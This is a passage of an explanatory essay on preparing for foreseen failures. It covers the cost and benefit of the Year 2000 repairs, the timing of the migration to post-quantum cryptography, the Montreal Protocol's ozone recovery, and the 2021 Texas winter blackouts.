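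Some Korean systems clearly went unrepaired. A provincial court summoned 170 people to appear for trial on 4 January 1900, about 900 families lost their heating, and registration systems went wrong at two hospitals. We can't tell from these failures whether engineers had repaired the country's banks, power stations and chip factories. South Korea's experience therefore suggests that people could live with small failures, but it doesn't show what would have happened if critical systems had gone unrepaired.

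### Has anyone measured the effect?

A statistical study could compare similar organisations that had spent different amounts. Anderson had come across a promising pair in Britain, where the water company that served Cambridge was spending about £30 million on the date error and a similar company in the north of England was spending around 1 percent of that. He doubted that their systems differed enough to justify the gap. If somebody had compared their failures in January, we might have learned more than from any comparison between Italy and the United States.

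In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the rollover, Quiggin said there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how severe the Year 2000 problem had been or on the costs and benefits of other responses. Australia put its total spending at A$12 billion. Its government's official account of the programme was 17 pages long and, Quiggin complained, did not attempt to weigh the benefits against the costs.

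The published lists of failures are too uneven to show whether the repairs prevented a disaster. The Senate committee's list has 24 entries for Japan and six for Italy, which may reflect how thoroughly each country reported its faults more than how many it had. A good study would also have to account for the fact that organisations with the most to lose tended to spend the most. Otherwise, heavy spenders could appear to have more failures than light spenders, even if every repair had worked.

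### Was the money well spent?

The case for repair is strongest for large systems that process dates constantly. Koskinen said that Los Angeles County had examined thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60 percent would have stopped, leaving the county unable to pay its staff or distribute benefits. The estimate comes from an organisation that had paid for the repairs, but Quiggin, in his later essay and the discussion below it, no longer disputed that the repair had been a success for big organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates.

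Nobody has established how long the disruption would have lasted without repairs, or how far it would have spread. Koskinen claimed that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, and that "the world as we knew it would end", if everybody had stopped work on the problem two years earlier. Quiggin's proposal was much milder, since he would still have repaired the most critical systems in advance.

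Organisations sometimes recover from the loss of their computers faster than experts expect. In the early 1990s a bomb in Bishopsgate, in the City of London, destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, but Anderson knew of no reports of firms going out of business. The bombing is an imperfect comparison with the Year 2000 problem, because it affected one district and engineers and suppliers elsewhere were free to help. Some work also cannot wait for repairs. A software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems told Quiggin that medical samples spoil while a laboratory's computers are down, and that the backlog then needs urgent attention.

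Most small firms could safely wait for date faults to appear before fixing them. According to the Senate committee's list, more than 15 percent of France's small businesses had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems. If that is correct, the faults were common but the firms dealt with them without serious disruption. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion said that more than 70 percent of American companies surveyed had experienced date faults before New Year, and that the public had heard about almost none of them. Quiggin took this as an admission that fix on failure had worked.

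Waiting sometimes harmed other people, however. Some shops did not install a free upgrade to their payment software, which then charged customers' credit cards more than once for the same purchase. Small firms could also wait safely because their banks and electricity suppliers had made their own repairs in advance.

The total spending is much harder to justify. The Senate committee considered it necessary, given what experts believed in 1998 and early 1999. That is a reasonable way to judge a decision made then, although the committee had spent almost two years urging people to make repairs. But this reasoning does not justify checks that continued after tests had shown the equipment was harmless.

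Quiggin's alternative, fix on failure, would have avoided only part of the cost. He thought the evidence for it was decisive by mid-1999, but organisations had already spent most of the money by then. The research firm International Data Corporation put total American spending at $134 billion, including about $34 billion in 1999, so stopping all work on the first day of that year would have saved at most about a quarter of the total.

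Some of the money also bought equipment that organisations would have needed anyway. Koskinen said that many companies had replaced old systems they already planned to replace within two or three years. Bringing a $1 million purchase forward by two years costs about $100,000 in interest at 5 percent, so counting the full price as a Year 2000 cost would overstate the cost of that replacement about tenfold.

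The fairest comparison would be with a cheaper programme that repaired critical systems, shared engineers' findings and left most other equipment alone. Nobody seems to have worked out what that would have cost, but some of the savings were possible at the time. Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to set up a central record of which medical equipment could handle the date change, because it could not verify what the makers told it. Anderson complained that hundreds of hospitals, medical schools and research institutes therefore had to write to the same suppliers and received the same evasive answers.

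## How do you schedule a repair when the date of the failure is unknown?

Organisations disagreed about how much of the Year 2000 error to repair, but they all knew they had until 1 January 2000. Nobody knows when, or whether, someone will build a quantum computer that can break the encryption now protecting bank payments, medical records and government messages. Engineers can already replace this encryption with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers, but they have to decide how quickly to do so.

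### What would a quantum computer break?

Two people who share a secret key can use it to scramble and unscramble their messages. Public-key encryption lets them agree on that key even if they have never met. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which only the user has. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it. Digital signatures use the keys in reverse. For example, a phone maker signs an update with its private key, and the phone checks the signature with the public key before installing the update.

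The two keys are mathematically related, so a method is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the public key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. In the common version, RSA-2048, that number has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. No known algorithm lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a reasonable time. Newer methods based on elliptic curves rely on a different problem, also too hard for ordinary computers.

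In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. His method for RSA relies on finding a repeating pattern. For example, when the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) are divided by 15, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half of four gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the two neighbours usually aren't factors themselves, but each shares a factor with the number, which an ordinary computer can easily extract.

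The slow step is finding the length of the pattern. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a version of the argument that a computer can check, calls this step order finding. For a 2,048-bit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to measure. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Shor's algorithm makes these combinations interfere in a way that reveals the length.

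Shor's algorithm, run on a quantum computer, could recover the key that two sides agree on at the start of a conversation. It does not break the shared-key encryption that scrambles the messages themselves, but a listener who has recorded the conversation could use the recovered key to read them. The listener can make the recording today and wait years for the machine, so installing better encryption next year will not protect messages recorded this year. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications, claims that it is already happening, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

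Signatures are different because a forger needs the machine when forging them. Old signatures remain safe for checking updates until the machine exists. After that, an attacker could pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for deciding when to start. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the old encryption, and z the number of years until a machine can break it. Some data will be at risk if

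x + y > z.

Suppose that x is 5, y is 7 and z is 8. Data that an organisation encrypts with the old method two years from now stops being sensitive in year 7, before the machine arrives in year 8. Data from year 4 is sensitive until year 9, so an attacker who recorded it can read it while it is still sensitive. The same is true of any data encrypted with the old method after the end of year 3, and some of the organisation's systems will use that method until year 7. The organisation therefore exposes data from the last four years of its migration, even though it finishes a year before the machine arrives.

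The answer changes quickly with z. The table keeps x at 5 and y at 7.

| Years until the machine (z) | Data at risk | Latest safe time to start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All seven years of the migration | 7 years ago |
| 8 | The last four years | 4 years ago |
| 10 | The last two years | 2 years ago |
| 12 | None | Now |
| 15 | None | In 3 years |
| 20 | None | In 8 years |

Different data in the same organisation can have very different values of x. A one-time login code needs to stay secret for a few minutes, while a patient's medical record may need to stay secret for 50 years. For the medical record, x + y is 57 years, so records that the hospital sends today are at risk under almost any forecast.

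Mosca's rule treats the whole migration as finishing at once, but an organisation can reduce the risk by choosing what to move first. If it spends the first three years moving systems that hold data that must stay secret for five years, it exposes none of that data. It can then spend the other four years on systems whose data is out of date within a year.

For signatures on software updates, x is zero, so the migration only has to finish before the quantum computer exists. But y can be very long. If a manufacturer sells a device in 2027 that will run for 15 years and can check updates only by the old method, it will still accept forgeable signatures in 2042. The NSA advises buyers to insist on post-quantum signatures in new hardware because replacing the checking mechanism later may mean replacing the device.

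### How has the forecast changed?

Researchers cannot observe z, so they estimate how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA-2048. Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that the attack would need 20 million physical qubits and take eight hours. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects to its four neighbours and makes about one error in every 1,000 operations.

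In 2025, Gidney kept those assumptions and reduced the requirement to less than one million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. He found a way to do the arithmetic with fewer logical qubits (1,399, down from about 6,190 in the 2019 design) and packed the idle ones more tightly. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) estimates that a single run of the 2025 design takes about 12 hours and that an average of 9.2 runs are needed, for a total of between four and five days.

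Some 2026 estimates were much lower because they assumed better hardware. *Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements* (2026) proposed combining several types of hardware in one machine, and its analysis of RSA-2048 assumed error rates of one in 2,000 or lower. Pappalardo (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, considered a type of qubit that almost never flips between 0 and 1 by mistake.

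| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Main hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, one error in 1,000 operations |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Pappalardo, 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with no bit-flips, and other errors at one in 2,000 |

The first two rows show progress in the method of attack, because the hardware is the same in both. The third also depends on hardware that nobody has built at that scale. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) left such estimates out of its chart of progress and noted that a small machine with demanding specifications may be harder to build than a large one with easier specifications.

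How far a smaller qubit requirement brings the date forward depends on how fast the hardware improves. If the number of usable qubits doubles every two years, a twentyfold reduction removes the need for a little over four doublings and brings the date forward by almost nine years. If the number doubles every year, the date moves by about four years. Neither rate is guaranteed, and the machine would also have to run for days with very few errors.

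The remaining uncertainty is larger than these revisions suggest. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) recalculated the requirement using error rates that superconducting machines had achieved, instead of the usual optimistic figure. The middle estimate was several times higher than usual, and the top of the 90 percent range was about forty times the bottom. At one doubling every two years, that gap equals more than ten years of progress.

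Official forecasts are vague. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that most industry experts expect a code-breaking quantum computer eventually, possibly as soon as the 2030s, and that some put it 10 to 20 years away. Germany's information security agency cut its estimate from 20 years to between 10 and 15, according to *Post-Quantum Deadlines Are Likely About to Compress. Here’s What I’m Seeing* (2026), a survey by a consultant who sells advice on the migration. The organisation in the earlier table could delay for eight years if the machine is 20 years away, or three years if it is 15 years away. If the machine is 10 years away, the organisation is already two years late.

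### The replacement methods

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent about ten years choosing replacements, while cryptographers around the world tried to break the candidates. It published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a shared key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds, even for a quantum computer, though nobody has proved this. SLH-DSA uses different mathematics and serves as a fallback if someone finds a weakness in lattice-based cryptography.

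The new methods produce larger signatures. A common elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420. A browser often receives five signatures when it connects to a website, so their total size would grow from 320 bytes to about 12,000. SLH-DSA signatures are larger still, at roughly 8,000 to 50,000 bytes each, and take longer to create.

An organisation can also use an old and a new method together, which engineers call a hybrid. Two computers agree on one secret by each method and combine the two secrets into a single key. In its 2026 memorandum to federal agencies, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (M-26-15), the White House budget office (OMB) explained that an attacker would then have to break both methods. It also warned that hybrids add complexity and take a lot of work, and described them as a stopgap.

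### Setting a deadline without a date

Because the date of the failure is unknown, governments have set their own deadlines for the repair. Most give earlier deadlines to the most sensitive systems, which fits Mosca's rule.

| | Plans or first steps | Most important systems | Remaining systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| EU roadmap | End of 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |
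| US civilian agencies | October 2026 | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to find their vulnerable encryption and write a plan by 2028, move their highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The EU roadmap, which member states' cybersecurity authorities published in June 2025, is voluntary. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would require every member state to have a policy for the transition.

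American agencies had been working towards a 2035 target under a presidential memorandum of May 2022. On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that brought forward part of this timetable. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) is numbered 14409 on the White House website, but the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, lists it as Executive Order 14412.

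The order's 2030 and 2031 deadlines cover only high-value and high-impact systems, and exclude national security systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the order had moved the deadline for the whole federal transition to 2030, but the order's text is narrower. OMB's memorandum, issued two days later, kept the 2035 deadline for the remaining systems. The NSA requires new purchases for national security systems to use post-quantum methods from 1 January 2027.

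The order may have its widest effect through government purchasing. It directed procurement officials to propose a rule requiring covered contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030. A supplier that has to add the new methods for the government can easily sell the same product to others, including owners who could not have persuaded the supplier themselves.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026), Google announced in March 2026 an earlier target of 2029 for its own migration. It cited progress in quantum computing, including some of its own. Microsoft aims for 2033. An organisation that depends on products from both companies cannot finish before the slower one does.

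Past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use, according to an October 2026 NIST road map described in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so at the same pace the change would finish between 2034 and 2044. The US deadline of 2030 gives the most important systems a little over six years from publication to change how they agree on keys.

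Even this may be too slow for data that must stay secret for a long time. If an agency encrypts a file by the old method just before the 2030 deadline, and the file must stay secret for ten years, it is safe only if nobody has the machine before the end of 2040. An earlier arrival is well within the range of expert forecasts. *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, told FedScoop the 2031 deadline was "too late. Way too late".

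### How far has the repair got?

Web traffic has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found in December 2026 that post-quantum encryption protected 73 percent of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. The figure covers only connections to Cloudflare and leaves out automated traffic. Browser makers and network companies could turn on hybrids through ordinary software updates, so most users didn't have to do anything. A hospital may have post-quantum encryption on its public website but not on its older internal systems.

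Cloudflare's 73 percent also covers only how computers agree on keys. Most websites still prove their identity with signatures that Shor's algorithm could forge. Replacing these signatures takes longer because the organisation that issues a signature, the website that presents it and every device that checks it must all support the new method. By May 2026 Amazon's cloud service could create ML-DSA signatures and issue certificates that use them, but only for private networks. The delay matters less for websites than for long-lived equipment, since nobody can forge a signature before the machine exists.

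GAO's audit of the 24 largest US agencies found much less progress inside government. Only one agency had a complete, prioritized list of its systems with vulnerable encryption, and another had no list. Eighteen said they lacked expertise in cryptography, and five used automated tools to check their inventories. None had tested post-quantum methods on its own systems, as MeriTalk's *GAO* reported. The audit covered February 2024 to September 2025, so it doesn't measure the effect of the June 2026 order.

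In 2024 OMB estimated that moving priority federal systems to the new methods would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Spread evenly, the yearly cost is less than 1 percent of what the same 24 agencies planned to spend on running their existing systems in 2025. However, the estimate excludes lower-priority systems and relies on assessments that the agencies called inaccurate. Much of the money would replace old equipment that cannot run the new methods. Much of the Year 2000 spending also went to replacing old equipment.

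OMB told agencies to submit their migration plans by 22 October 2026. The plans go to two White House offices rather than to the public, and no one seems to have published a count of how many had arrived by early December. The Defense Department, which has its own strategy with targets of 2030 and 2031, had not released its implementation plan by mid-November.

### The case for waiting

Some experts doubt that the machine will be built soon enough to justify the hurry. In 2025 Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus published a mocking paper in which they matched the records for quantum factoring with an old home computer, an abacus and a dog. They argued that researchers had set those records by choosing numbers that were easy to factor, or by letting ordinary computers do the difficult part. China's largest machines in the consultant's survey had 180 and 504 qubits in 2026. The lower of Gidney's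 two estimates is about two thousand times the larger of those figures.

Factoring records give little warning, however, because most of the difficulty lies in building enough reliable logical qubits to run any long calculation. Pappalardo proposed a smaller code-breaking problem as a milestone, which would need about 6,700 cat qubits, compared with 23,000 for RSA-2048. A team that reached it would already have more than a quarter of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048, and everyone else might have only a few years left to finish a ten-year migration.

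Moving early also risks choosing a method that later fails. In July 2022 NIST kept a method called SIKE as a candidate for a future standard. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it before the end of the month. Their attack defeated its weakest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Anyone who had replaced old encryption with SIKE alone to guard against a possible future attack would have been vulnerable immediately.

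A milder warning came on 30 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, written with the help of an unreleased model. One described a quantum attack on some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack's running time grows more slowly with key size than that of earlier attacks, but it starts so high that the new attack is far slower at the key sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, called the attack's scale "galactic" in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), though it expected others to improve the attack.

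Anthropic became less confident in the two standards over the long run but still considered them among the strongest available. Some people in the cryptocurrency industry thought the company had caused needless alarm, and The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes one of them in its title. The panel recommended continuing the migration, because breaking the old methods would take far fewer quantum resources than the new attack. It also advised organisations to use hybrids and to design systems that can quickly replace a method that fails.

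When two computers agree on a key, using a hybrid of the old and new methods removes much of the risk of moving early. If ML-KEM fails, a properly built hybrid is still as strong as the old method alone. Timing is harder for signatures in hardware, because a manufacturer that waits for more confidence in the new methods sells more devices with the old ones. The manufacturer can avoid relying on lattices by using SLH-DSA if the device can handle its larger signatures.

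Delay makes more sense for systems that hold less sensitive data. Suppose a migration costs 100 and the interest rate is 5 percent. Waiting a year saves 5 but leaves another year of data under the old encryption. If losing that data would cost 200, the delay is worthwhile only if there is less than a 2.5 percent chance that someone will record it and be able to break the encryption while the data is still sensitive. If the loss would cost only 20, the threshold rises to 25 percent. Waiting may save more than the interest if the owner is already due to buy new equipment that will include the repair. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar distinction in December 2026, when he urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up but recommended "a measured approach" for most others.

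### An attacker who has reason to keep quiet

An organisation that missed a date fault in 1999 would often find out within days, when a program printed nonsense or stopped. When an attacker decrypts an organisation's old messages, nothing goes wrong in the organisation's own systems, so it may learn of the loss only when the attacker uses the information, or never. A repair at that point would protect future messages but could not make the old ones secret again. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity adviser at a law firm, told congressional staff in November 2026 that policymakers usually pay for security after an incident, and that "if we do that in this case, we lose," according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*.

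The failure may also happen without anyone announcing it. A company would probably publicise a machine that could break RSA-2048, but an intelligence agency would gain most by letting its targets go on trusting their encryption. Britain broke Germany's Enigma cipher during the Second World War and kept this secret until the 1970s. An organisation that waits to hear of a working machine before migrating could therefore start years after an agency began reading its messages.

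## What do other foreseen failures show?

Nobody knows yet whether the move to new encryption will prevent a disaster, because the machine that would cause it does not exist. The results of some older cases are known. Governments acted on a warning about the ozone layer, which is now recovering. Power companies in Texas mostly ignored a warning about cold weather, and ten years later the grid failed. The 2038 date error is still more than a decade away, but engineers have already repaired much of the software it affects.

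### The ozone warning

Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. Most ozone lies in the stratosphere, between 15 and 30 kilometres above the ground. From the 1930s, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, spray cans and foam because these chemicals do not burn, poison people or react with other substances.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it to another oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way.

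The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but over the next few years the danger seemed to shrink. The US National Academy of Sciences forecast in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16.5 percent of the world's ozone. By 1984 it had cut the figure to between 2 and 4 percent, which a government could have cited as a reason to wait.

A year later, British scientists in Antarctica reported that the ozone overhead each spring had fallen by more than a third. The forecasts had missed this ozone hole because they left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles that form in the very cold air over Antarctica. Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause, but nobody had predicted where the first severe damage would appear or how soon.

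In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The decisive measurements came from research flights over Antarctica that month.

### Why did countries join?

A country that banned CFCs on its own would have paid the whole cost of switching and received only a small part of the benefit. The negotiators therefore made it expensive to stay outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

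Suppose that switching to other chemicals costs a country $12 million, and that staying out of the treaty costs it $3 million in lost exports for every tenth of the world market that members hold. Joining becomes cheaper than staying out once members hold more than 40 percent of the market, even for a government that cares nothing about ozone. The protocol took effect only after countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no early member risked paying for the repair almost alone. As in the game of the two firms that exchange data, each government needed confidence that the others would act.

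The treaty also helped create the substitutes it depended on. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had slowed its search for alternatives around 1980 because it saw no market for more expensive chemicals. Limits on CFCs guaranteed that market. In 1988 the company promised to stop making CFCs.

Expert panels advised the members of the Montreal Protocol on how fast they could phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. One panel assessed the science, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third, staffed largely by engineers from the industries concerned, reported which uses had workable alternatives. Members could then tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covered, and the change bound every member without a new round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They kept exemptions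 for a few uses, such as asthma inhalers.

Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply, but China and India would not join on those terms alone. In 1990 members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' additional costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that every country has since ratified the treaty and none has used its right to withdraw.

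The Fund now has less money. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new. They had provided a record $965 million for the previous three years. KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the Fund needed $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion.

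Much of this money pays to correct a side effect of the first repair. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 commits countries to cut HFC use by 80 percent by 2047.

### The world without the treaty

The evidence of what would have happened without action is better for the ozone layer than for the Year 2000 repair, because the atmosphere follows known physical and chemical laws. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3 percent a year. The simulated world lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065.

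Some of the damage would have come suddenly. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then collapsed to nearly zero within five years. Changes in circulation had cooled the air enough for the reactions behind the Antarctic hole to begin there. Someone judging the danger by ozone measurements from that region would have seen no warning for decades. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes, which include most of Europe and the United States.

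The simulation omits the effect of the extra CFCs on sea surface temperature, as a scientist noted in *It's official*, a blog post about the study on all-geo. A later simulation, by Paul Young and colleagues in 2021, suggested that such omissions made the unregulated world look too mild. They estimated that CFCs and ultraviolet damage to plants would together have added about 2.5 °C to global warming by 2100.

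A greater uncertainty is how soon governments would have acted without the treaty, which no model of the atmosphere can predict. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans before the treaty, and other governments would surely have acted at some point as the hole spread and skin cancers increased. The simulations therefore show how much harm the chemicals could have done, which is q in the earlier formula, but they overstate how much the treaty itself prevented, especially if governments would have acted soon without it.

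Waiting would still have caused lasting harm because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated in 2015 that, without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013 and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. If governments had begun only then, the damage would have kept growing long after they stopped production.

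Researchers can also check whether ozone is recovering because levels of these chemicals are falling. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, simulated the pattern that this fall should produce across different heights and months, and found the same pattern in satellite measurements since 2005. Natural swings in the weather can raise total ozone for a few years, but they are unlikely to produce that pattern.

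### Unreported CFC-11

By 2010 every member of the Montreal Protocol was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used in foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked some, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes, or about 25 percent, although countries were reporting almost no production.

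Stations in South Korea and Japan recorded high levels of CFC-11 when air arrived from eastern China, and in 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues attributed 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in emissions to that region. The Environmental Investigation Agency had also contacted Chinese foam companies, many of which admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China increased its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

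This episode shows that independent measurement can catch what reports leave out, and that the treaty's reporting system alone was not enough, since the factories had been breaking the rules for about six years before anyone outside noticed. But nobody traced the rest of the increase, partly because large areas have no monitoring station upwind or downwind. In November 2026, members discussed adding stations but could not agree on the arrangements, the Ozone Secretariat reported. They also considered a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas.

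### When will the ozone layer recover?

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5 percent of the chemicals that damage ozone. If policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

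Some newer estimates put recovery later. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) put the hole's recovery in the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in Nature Communications, which found that a loophole in the treaty could delay recovery by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators expected their use to decline and only 0.5 percent to escape. Instead, use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent escapes. The study puts recovery at middle latitudes at about 2073, which implies 2066 without the leaks. That doesn't match the 2040 date for the same regions, so the two estimates evidently define recovery differently.

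The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the treaty's progress. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. Anyone judging the treaty by that year alone would have thought it was failing, but the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

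### The Texas grid

In severe cold, water freezes in the thin pipes that connect a power plant's pressure gauges to its boilers, so the controls receive false readings and shut the plant down. Ice on the blades stops wind turbines. Gas wells freeze, and gas plants run out of fuel. Owners can prevent much of this with insulation, heating cables and windbreaks, which are common in colder states.

Texas had plenty of warning that cold could shut down its power plants. Cold forced blackouts in December 1989, and the state's regulator recommended improvements, but many plant owners did not maintain them. In February 2011 another freeze shut down about 200 generating units and cut power to about 3.2 million customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's technical standards, investigated and recommended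 winter protection. NERC then published voluntary guidelines. Texas collected plants' emergency plans but did not require owners to protect their equipment.

Regulators could also argue that the market gave owners a strong reason to prepare, but the return on preparing was uncertain. The Texas grid paid generators up to $9,000 a megawatt-hour when power was scarce, so a 500-megawatt plant that stopped during a shortage could miss out on $4.5 million an hour. Insulation earned a plant nothing in a mild winter, and an owner could not know whether the next severe freeze would come in two years or twenty.

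In February 2021, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation in Texas was out of action for more than two days, equal to nearly half of the highest winter demand the state's grid had ever met, according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). The grid operator, ERCOT, cut off customers to keep demand in line with supply. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

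The failure could have been much worse. Generators on a grid turn in step, and they slow down when demand exceeds supply, which lowers the grid's frequency. If the frequency stays too low for nine minutes, many plants disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. ERCOT brought the frequency back up after a little over four minutes. If it had not, the whole grid might have collapsed, and restarting it could have taken weeks.

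The blackouts were meant to save the grid, but they also stopped some of the equipment that supplied gas to power plants, because most gas companies had not told their electricity suppliers which sites were essential. Investigators traced about 44 percent of the generating failures to freezing equipment and 31 percent to fuel problems. In 81 percent of the freezing failures, the temperature was above the minimum at which the unit was supposed to work.

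Texas health officials counted 246 deaths, about two-thirds of them from cold. They relied largely on death certificates, which can miss a person whose heart failed in a freezing house. BuzzFeed News compared total deaths that week with the number expected and estimated about 700 excess deaths, with a range of roughly 430 to 980. Neither figure measures deaths from the blackouts alone, because such a severe freeze would have killed some people even if the power had stayed on.

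### Would winter protection have worked?

Rich Glick, FERC's chairman, said of the proposals made after 2011 that "those recommendations were not acted on", according to Daily Energy Insider's *FERC, NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages*. The measures could have helped, since the investigators estimated that protecting just four types of component could have cut the capacity lost to freezing in Texas by about two-thirds. The fuel shortages would have remained, so there would probably still have been blackouts, but smaller and shorter ones.

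El Paso, which is in Texas but on the western US grid, offers a rough comparison. Its power company suffered badly in 2011 and then spent money on winter protection, including a new plant designed for extreme cold. In 2021 only about 3,000 of its customers lost power, and only for a few minutes. However, the cold was milder there, and the company could buy electricity from neighbouring states, while most of Texas could buy very little. The comparison supports winter protection but doesn't show how much of the difference was due to it.

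The repair also seems to have been worth its cost. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas valued the electricity customers went without at $4.3 billion. If such a freeze happens once in ten years, Texas could reasonably spend up to $430 million a year to prevent the loss. The economists estimated that protecting the gas power plants that had failed would cost less than $95 million in total. The $4.3 billion excludes burst pipes and deaths, so the true benefit would have been larger.

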